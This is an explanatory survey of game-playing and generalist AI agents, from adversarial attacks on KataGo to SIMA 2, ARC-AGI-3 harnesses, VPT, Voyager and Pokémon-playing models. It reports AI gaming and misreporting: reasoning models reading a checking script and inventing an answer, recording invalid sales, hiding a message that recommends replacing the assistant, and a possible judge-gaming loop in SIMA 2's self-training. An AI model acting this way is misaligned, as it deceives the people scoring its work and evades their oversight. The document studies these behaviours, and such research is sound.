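Players of the board game Go place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) changed the opponent but kept the rules and the board the same. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before it moves.

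The researchers trained an adversary with a method they call victim-play. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only the adversary learned from the games. When searching for a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It began with earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

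The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained some of the adversary's stones. After Wang and colleagues blocked early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one exposed a real weakness in play. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, with search set high enough for KataGo to play well above the best human level. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Through most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above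 99%, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it, and it used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. A Go expert among the researchers studied its games, learned its strategy and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other Go programs had the same weakness, although the adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

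The split-pushing team in OpenAI's Arena had found a similar gap in OpenAI Five, another product of self-play.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning. After further training it won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two others:

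- **Training on example positions.** A new adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at a modest but still superhuman search setting. It had a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. KataGo's developer added examples of the latest attacks, and yet another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, this time with a very large search.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could beat the adversaries from all the earlier ones. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games at the modest setting.
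- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's image-style network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional level. Ring attacks beat it as well.

Patching KataGo made it harder to attack, especially when it searched deeply. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than against variants that a person would find just as easy to handle. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, may produce sturdier agents than self-play, though it would take more computing power.

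### From toy games to reasoning models

The Go result is harder to dismiss as a toy case than the CoinRun one. The CoinRun agents were small networks trained only on CoinRun, and the researchers had deliberately made their training ambiguous. KataGo was far better than any human, its opponents could only make legal moves, and Go is competitive by nature. As Tseng and colleagues argue, robustness should have been easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else.

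The objection is strongest against the Breakout result, because newer agents no longer learn from scratch. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini model as generalizing broadly, unlike the "brittle" early agents, for which it cites Kansky and colleagues. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but a model trained on much of the internet has plausibly learned more about what paddles and coins are for than those early agents did.

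The boat race has a closer modern counterpart in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, usually after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told such models to win at chess and found that they sometimes exploited the test itself instead of relying on good moves. A single chess set-up is again something of a toy, so Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which did not involve writing code. They counted an action as an exploit if it scored highly and neither the developers nor the users would have wanted it.

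In one setting, the model has to complete tasks stored in several files, one of which is empty. According to the prompt, the check only requires an answer to every task in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking script and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, a sales assistant can only reach its quota by recording an invalid sale, such as one made by a colleague. In a third, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

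Every leading model the researchers tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploits rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%, so a model that started at 10% would end up between about 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

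The boat agent learned its trick through reinforcement learning in the same game where it used it. The language models exploited tasks unlike those in their training, so the evidence does not quite show that reinforcement learning taught them to look for loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot say whether the models had been rewarded for similar tricks in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Part of the increase in cheating also reflects ability, because before the extra training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

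None of the settings involves long programming jobs or the use of a whole computer, and a few are deliberately artificial, such as a multiple-choice question in which the model is told which wrong answer will score best. Some instructions may also have been ambiguous about what the user wanted. The researchers reply that the intended behaviour can't have been too hard to recognise, because in most settings at least one model rarely exploited the scoring.

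Unlike the boat, language models can be told what not to do. An explicit ban cut invalid sales to almost zero. In the file-based setting, permission to skip an impossible task reduced invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still gave them 7% of the time. Both measures worked less well when the model had to write code that passed a faulty test. The bans also named the exact exploit, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to help less in real use, where nobody can list every loophole beforehand.

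## Tests in worlds the agent had not seen

Raising a paddle or moving a coin changes one thing in a game the agent otherwise knows. A generalist agent would also have to cope with games it has never played, where the screens, menus and rules are all new. Researchers test this by keeping whole games out of training and then having the agent play them. The results were poor for years, but improved a great deal once developers started from language models instead of training agents from scratch.

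### Universe and its thousand environments

OpenAI released Universe on December 5, 2016. An agent in Universe saw the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements. In principle, it could use any program a person can, without access to its code. The release had about a thousand environments. Most were small Flash games, and the others included the Atari games and 80 simple browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering an email in a simulated inbox.

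OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in Universe to quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments, which it thought would be a major step towards general intelligence. Agents of the time started from scratch on each game and pressed buttons at random through tens of millions of trials. OpenAI gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten a world champion but could not play a different board game if someone explained the rules to it.

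Rewards were an immediate problem. Researchers could read an Atari game's score from the console's memory, but every Flash game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate network to read the number off the screen. Only 100 of the Flash games had a reward at launch. Even a correctly read score could be the wrong training goal, as in the CoastRunners boat race.

OpenAI's first agents did well on some individual tasks. One learned Pong in an hour and scored +17, where a perfect win is +21. People scored only −11 on the same version because it ran at four times the usual speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. It failed on some browser tasks because random clicking almost never completed them, but agents that imitated recordings of people could solve them. Each agent was tested on the task it had trained on, so these results show that the interface worked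 but are not evidence that the agents could transfer what they learned to new tasks.

OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer "in upcoming weeks". It hoped Universe would advance agents as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had advanced image recognition, where error rates fell from 28% to 3% in six years. That did not happen, and OpenAI later marked the Universe code as deprecated and sent users to Gym Retro, its library of emulated console games. OpenAI's 2018 transfer contest used only the Sonic the Hedgehog series, with new levels for the final test, which was much closer to CoinRun than to Universe's original goal. Universe may have come too early, before there were pretrained models for an agent to start from.

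### Gato and the single stream of tokens

DeepMind's Gato learned by imitation, so it needed no rewards. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. It played Atari games, controlled simulated bodies, stacked blocks with a real robot arm, captioned photographs and held conversations.

The difficulty is that these tasks have nothing in common on the surface. A joystick has a few positions, a robot arm has joint angles, and a conversation has words. Reed and colleagues turned all of them into tokens, the small numbered pieces in which language models read and write:

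- Text became pieces of words, each with a number below 32,000.
- Images became patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses were whole numbers already and stayed as they were.
- Continuous values, such as a motor command, were squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 and rounded into one of 1,024 bins. The bins took the numbers from 32,000 upwards. A command of 0.5 falls into bin 768, so it becomes token 32,768.

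A recorded game is then one long sequence of alternating observations and actions. Gato is trained like a language model, except that it only has to predict the text and the actions. When Gato plays, software adds the current screen to the sequence, the network produces the next action tokens, and the software converts them into a button press or a motor command, then adds the next screen.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The expert was usually the specialised program Gato had learned from. Unlike DeepMind's Atari player, Gato used one set of weights for every task, so the result shows breadth. It does not measure transfer, because Gato had trained on these tasks.

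In 2022, Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato, a network trained on hundreds of tasks, could learn four new ones, including the Atari game Boxing. They wanted to prompt Gato with a demonstration of each new task, but a demonstration was too long for the 1,024 tokens it could process at once. Instead they trained it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with a network trained from scratch. Gato's earlier training helped on some of the tasks but not on Boxing, even though it had included many other Atari games.

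### SIMA 1

Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024) worked only in three-dimensional games and followed instructions. It received the screen image and a short written request, such as "Go to the campfire", and responded with the keyboard and mouse. The developers trained it to imitate people in several commercial games and a few research environments.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) compares a general agent, trained on many games, with specialists of the same design, each trained on one game. The general agent beat the specialists by 67% on average, so training on other games helped it in each one. The SIMA Team also trained agents on all the games but one. In the game left out, such an agent did nearly as well on average as the specialist for that game.

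How much transfer this result shows depends on how good the specialists were. In later tests on the game ASKA, the first SIMA could generally do only the most basic things, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. Its image recognition came from a pretrained model, but it learned language from scratch, so it understood only words that appeared in its training games.

### How Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2

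The second version, SIMA 2, from 2025, replaced most of this with a language model. It uses Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models, to write key presses and mouse movements as text, which software then carries out. It can also write out its reasoning and reply to the user. It gets no hidden information from the game. Google DeepMind trained it in ten environments, seven of them commercial games.

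The largest part of the training data is human play. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions while the other played. The second method is slower, but the instruction comes before the action, whereas a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do.

Human recordings contain no inner reasoning or conversation with a user. The developers therefore made what they call bridge data by having the larger Gemini Pro model add reasoning and dialogue to a fairly small number of good recordings, matching what was on the screen at each moment. These examples connect the base model's ability to reason about a red house, for instance, with the human recordings of how to walk to one. The developers also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would not lose its ability to converse.

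Reinforcement learning came last. Each task had a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. Some tasks also gave extra rewards for following instructions well.

*SIMA 2* reports that in the training games, the agent's success rate was about twice that of the first version and close to that of experienced human players under the same time limits. Some of those limits were as short as three seconds, and the players did better without them. The agent was still clearly worse than the players at combat and gathering resources.

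Some of the tasks also test controllability by failing the agent if it keeps acting for too long after it has done what it was told to do. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were never tested this way.

### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

Google DeepMind left two games out of SIMA 2's training so that it could use them for the main test. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that went on sale in June 2024. The other was Minecraft, the building game that Voyager and VPT also played. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, each with 15 starting configurations.

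SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, while the first SIMA completed tasks in two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both games. The count of 26 measures range more than reliability, because it does not show how many of the 15 attempts in each category succeeded.

People new to the games also scored low. Google DeepMind recruited players who knew video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. People learn so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks, which is an important difference from the agents. The human tests also covered only 16 Minecraft tasks and 25 ASKA tasks, and people failed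 because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. Google DeepMind warns against reading too much into the comparison.

SIMA 2 had never acted in Minecraft, but the game was not entirely new to it. Gemini had learned from the internet, which has a lot of writing and video about Minecraft, so the agent already had information about what coal is and which creatures are enemies, such as zombies. ASKA is the better test of the two because it is so recent, although it has many features in common with the training games, including crafting, building and combat. The developers also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unusual suction tool, and in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates worlds as the player moves through them. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk with a person telling it what to do. These demonstrations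 are weaker evidence because they have no success rates.

SIMA 2 needed both knowledge from text and training on actions. In the ten training environments, untuned Gemini models succeeded only 3.2% of the time for Flash-Lite and 7.0% for the stronger Pro model, even after considerable work on the prompts. The first SIMA was trained on actions but lacked the language model, and it did badly in new games.

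### What the extra training cost

Training a model on one thing can make it worse at others. Google DeepMind compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three standard tests:

| Test | Change after imitation learning | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

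These changes are relative, so a model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48%. *SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, which seems too mild a term for a loss of about a fifth in science and a sixth in mathematics. Still, other groups have found that training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation, and SIMA 2 kept that ability. The result counts against the idea that one network can learn new kinds of skill without getting worse at others.

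### Learning from its own attempts

Google DeepMind then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human recordings. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempted them. A second Gemini model used video of each attempt to score it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts.

At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in ASKA.

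The same kind of model, Gemini, acted as the judge both in training and in measuring the result, so the agent's score could have improved even if it had only learned to produce videos that Gemini rated highly. That would repeat the CoastRunners problem, with a language model in place of the points counter. The developers had adjusted the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings.

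A second experiment is more reassuring because it included a result, building a shelter, that can be confirmed without relying on the judge's opinion. After practice on tasks that Gemini chose, with a person giving the instructions, SIMA 2 got much further through ASKA's sequence of buildings and tools than before and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA is no longer an unseen game after such practice, so what matters there is how fast the agent learns. In Genie 3, practice in city scenes also raised scores on most tasks in natural landscapes that SIMA 2 had not practised in, though Gemini was again the judge.

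The developers report that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that take many steps of reasoning and with checking whether it has reached its goal. It also has difficulty with precise control and reliable vision in complex scenes. Its memory is short because a longer one would make it too slow to play in real time. In some experiments, the developers worked around this by having Gemini Pro periodically look at the recent video, write a summary for itself and send SIMA 2 its next instruction.

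### Lumine and Game-TARS

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published two similar agents in late 2025. One of them, Lumine, learned from people playing Genshin Impact, a large fantasy adventure game, and could finish a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as a person. ByteDance reports that it then completed the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, with no further training. That is longer than any unaided play Google DeepMind reports for SIMA 2 in an unseen game. But the same studio made both of Lumine's games, and they share many conventions, so they probably differ less from each other than Minecraft does from SIMA 2's training games.

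Game-TARS trained on a much wider mix of games and other computer use. Its developers report about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, and performance close to that of human beginners in unfamiliar browser games. The claims for SIMA 2, Lumine and Game-TARS are hard to rank because each team chose its own test tasks and nobody has run all three agents on the same set of unseen games.

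### ARC-AGI-3

In these games the agent has to work out what to do and also press the right keys quickly enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that removes the time pressure. Its games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. They take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from the internet would help as little as possible. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, and the private games' rules overlap little with those of the public ones.

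The scoring rewards quick learning. For each level,

score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

where the human figure comes from people who completed that level on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions as they did gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. A cap stops an agent from gaining much by being faster than people. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that solved only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would get 6.7%.

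When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. These four models were mostly failing at the tutorials.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was the requirement for a game to qualify. Many individual attempts failed. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

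In a 2025 trial with six games, the winning entry used a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no learning. It kept a map of every screen it had reached, recorded which actions it had tried there, and worked through the rest systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and easily beat the agents based on leading language models. The language models of 2025 apparently did not keep good track of what they had already tried.

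### The same model in two harnesses

Scores rose quickly over the summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on July 24. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model on the same private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The first run used the maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before each move, and the second used a lower setting. With the second harness at maximum effort, the model scored 98.6%, so almost all of the gap came from the harness.

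A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored just 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and the brief notes in its replies, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

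OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its private working from one turn to the next, and when the record grew too long, the model summarised it instead of losing the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on the private games show the same thing:

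| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it, in this case the two that OpenAI had described. How much Astra reasoned before each move hardly affected its results with those features but affected them a great deal without them, probably because much of the reasoning then went into recovering what Astra had understood a turn earlier. The better runs also cost less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for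 each game they attempted.

The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with it. The other column is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do in an unfamiliar game, because OpenAI uses these memory settings in its own products. Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, its own among them, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

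Some harnesses raise scores in ways that do not count as generality. A team at Duke University built one around three of the public games and let the model run code to search its own past moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score on a further game stayed at 0%. The foundation concludes that the model could read the screen and that the harness's designers had supplied part of the strategy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an extreme case, a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible, which scores 95.3% on the public games. OpenAI's memory settings contain nothing about these games, so this objection does not apply to the 99.9%.

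It is harder to settle whether models were trained for the benchmark. The foundation believes that developers' models had learned its two earlier benchmarks in training, whether or not the developers intended it. It cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green, although the prompt never mentioned it. A developer could likewise generate thousands of small grid games and train a model on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as plausible for Opus 5 and notes that Anthropic has not explained the gain. The private games would still be new to a model trained this way, but their general style would not, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from such training.

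Even so, with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Learning the rules of a new game in fewer moves than a person is a large advance on Gato, which needed fresh demonstrations for each new task. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a fixed goal. They do not test whether an agent can handle a website that changes overnight or a user's incomplete request.

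Astra did much better with the memory it had in the Provider Adapter harness, but that memory also made it harder to inspect. Much of what Astra carries forward there is private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes Astra carried from turn to turn, which had become a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves.

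## Human video and language-model knowledge in Minecraft and Pokémon

Knowledge from the internet helps with much of Minecraft and Pokémon, whereas ARC-AGI-3 was designed to leave out anything it would help with. People have posted hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft video, and the text that language models learn from covers Pokémon extensively. Both games are also so long that an agent with no prior knowledge has little chance of getting far.

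### Sixty presses for one log

Minecraft puts the player in a huge, randomly generated landscape with no set goal. Most people work through its tech tree, in which each tool makes the next one possible. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, and uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

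*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) measured how long these steps take with a keyboard and mouse, counting 20 actions a second. A proficient player typically needs 50 seconds (970 actions) to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) to make stone tools. A diamond pickaxe usually takes more than 20 minutes (24,000 actions).

An agent that presses buttons at random doesn't get past the first step. Breaking off a log takes 60 attack presses in a row, even when the character is already facing the tree. If the agent attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent almost never gets a reward to learn from. Even a lucky success would not teach it much, because with the Atari player's discount of 0.99, a reward 970 actions away counts for 0.99⁹⁷⁰, or about 0.00006, of its full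 value.

The controls cause part of the difficulty. Earlier agents with simplified controls had obtained diamonds, though only in about 0.1% of 15-minute games. Baker and colleagues kept the human controls because they wanted their agent to learn from people.

### Learning from video with VPT

Minecraft videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so a policy cannot imitate them directly. OpenAI's VPT used a second network to fill in the keys:

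1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement.
2. An inverse dynamics model, which is a network that infers actions from their effects, learned to recover the key presses from the pictures.
3. The researchers searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter cut this to about 70,000 hours by removing channel logos, pictures of the player's face and the wrong game modes.
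4. The inverse dynamics model labelled the 70,000 hours, and a policy network with half a billion parameters learned to imitate them.
5. The researchers trained the policy further on narrower sets of recordings, and then with reinforcement learning.

This works because inferring a past action is much easier than choosing the next one. The inverse dynamics model estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ)

which is the probability of action a at moment t, given all n frames of a clip, including the later ones. If the character is in the air in the next frame, the player probably pressed jump. The policy has to produce

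π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

from only the frames so far, so it has to predict what the player wants to do. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. It got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings kept out of its training.

Recording 70,000 hours of play along with the key presses would have cost millions of dollars. Training the inverse dynamics model on more than about 100 hours of recordings hardly made its labels more useful, and Baker and colleagues estimated that the recordings they actually needed cost about $2,000.

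Each stage of training took the agent further up the tech tree:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a random start | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of video | 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for proficient players; no tools |
| The same, then imitation of paid players building houses | 213 times as many crafting tables; wooden and stone tools |
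| Imitation of video, then reinforcement learning | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Imitation of video, then of early-game video, then reinforcement learning | In ten-minute games: iron pickaxe in over 80%, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People given the same ten minutes made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent did better than people on the first two and much worse on the last, but it was the first program known to make a diamond pickaxe.

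Besides using video, the researchers rewarded the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe and ran the reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

They also had to stop the agent from losing what it had learned from the videos. It had seen people smelt iron, but smelting earns no reward until the agent can reliably get the ore and build a furnace. By then, reinforcement learning may have overwritten the skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers added a penalty that grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the original policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, and the agent made nothing more advanced than crafting tables.

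VPT could not follow requests because it chose its actions based only on the frames it had seen. Early experiments with the videos' captions made it only weakly steerable.

### One cycle of Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used knowledge GPT-4 had already learned from text, without training any network. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, describes Voyager as one agent that picks tasks, one that writes code and one that checks the result. All three are GPT-4 with different prompts.

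Suppose the character has some cobblestone and is ready for a new task. One cycle then goes like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the character's inventory, health, position and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. The prompt asks for something new but not too hard, and GPT-4 proposes making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, drafts general advice for the task. The harness uses this advice to find the five most relevant programs in a library of saved skills.
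3. GPT-4 writes a short program in JavaScript, which can call the saved skills.
4. The program runs in the game and returns a message that it cannot make sticks because it is two planks short. If it had asked for an item that doesn't exist, such as an "acacia axe", it would have returned an error.
5. GPT-4 receives the code and the message, and adds a step that checks for planks and gathers more wood if necessary.
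6. After the new program runs, the checking prompt compares the task with the character's inventory. If the shovel is missing, GPT-4 suggests what to change and the code goes back for another round. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
7. If the shovel is there, the harness saves the program with a description, so that later programs can use it.

Voyager stores everything it learns in the programs it saves, and GPT-4 stays the same. People can read those programs more easily than a skill stored in a network's weights. People can also choose the tasks or check the results in Voyager's place. With such help, Voyager built a house, although it could not see what it was building.

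Voyager played Minecraft through a programming interface called Mineflayer rather than from pixels. One line of Voyager's code can mine a log, which takes 60 consecutive presses with VPT's controls. Voyager also received the names of nearby blocks as text. Wang and colleagues therefore did not compare it with agents that play from the screen, and their results do not show whether GPT-4 could have controlled the mouse.

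### Voyager against other agents and without its parts

Voyager's researchers ran their tests in MineDojo, an open-source framework for Minecraft research. Minecraft has no score, so they measured progress by the items an agent discovered, the tools it made and the distance it travelled. SIMA 2's later test used set tasks, so its results are not comparable with Voyager's.

No language-model agent of the time worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three made for text tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into smaller ones. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds each agent took to make its first tool of each kind, over three runs of up to 160 rounds each.

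| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without saved skills | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager also discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. The often-quoted claim that it was up to 15.3 times faster comes from the wooden tools, where AutoGPT needed 92 rounds and Voyager 6. AutoGPT's figure has a spread of plus or minus 72 over only three runs, so the exact ratio is unreliable, though the gap is too large to be due to luck alone. The researchers also built AutoGPT's Minecraft version themselves, and its developers might have made a better one.

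The ablations are more informative about why Voyager worked:

- With random tasks instead of ones chosen by GPT-4, it discovered 93% fewer items, partly because it faced some tasks before it had what they required.
- Without the check on whether a task had succeeded, it discovered 73% fewer.
- With GPT-4 writing the code, it found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.
- Without saved skills, its progress levelled off late in the run.

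Voyager's saved skills seem to matter less than the emphasis on them suggests. Voyager made its first wooden and stone tools about as quickly without them. In a second test, the character started with nothing in a new world and had to make four items, including a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its saved skills and in 11 without them. The skills did reduce the average number of rounds it needed from about 30 to about 19. AutoGPT had no successes without Voyager's skills and four with them.

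Without the library, much of Voyager's remaining ability comes from GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft. The new items were unfamiliar to Voyager, but GPT-4's training data probably included instructions for making a compass. GPT-4's knowledge was sometimes wrong. It proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and wrote programs that used cobblestone as fuel. It also made mistakes when prompted to check results. For example, it did not count spider string in the inventory as proof that the character had beaten a spider.

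### Claude and Gemini play in public

In the early Pokémon games, the player walks through towns and mazes, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The game mostly waits for the player's input, so a slow language model can play it. David Hershey of Anthropic started a livestream called Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025, and independent developers then created similar streams for GPT and Gemini, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*. Hershey wanted to see how Claude handled a very long task.

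Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a paragraph before every button press. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, published that April, describes the model getting stuck in the Viridian Forest maze, sometimes for days. The model had failed to finish Pokémon Red in several runs. Hershey said it would act on a guess for hours, but earlier models would have done so more or less forever.

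Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two runs streamed by Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google. The first ended on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. The second began on May 22 with a fixed harness and took 406.5 hours, or about 17 days.

The harness did a lot of the work:

- It read the game's memory and turned the screen into text, with labels for water, grass, walls and exits.
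- It kept a map of every place the character had explored and counted the visits.
- It had the model summarise its actions every 100 turns and compress the summaries every 1,000.
- Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini looked for mistakes in what the first was doing.
- Two more copies, with their own prompts, planned routes and solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders.

These were still difficult problems for a language model. The route planner had only a text description of the map and usually just a prompt, yet it found paths of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Gemini also showed some ingenuity. A quirk in how the harness timed button presses trapped it on a single square for four hours, until it escaped by flying to another town. No ordinary player could have got stuck there, so Gemini cannot have read the solution in a guide.

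### Errors that lasted for hours

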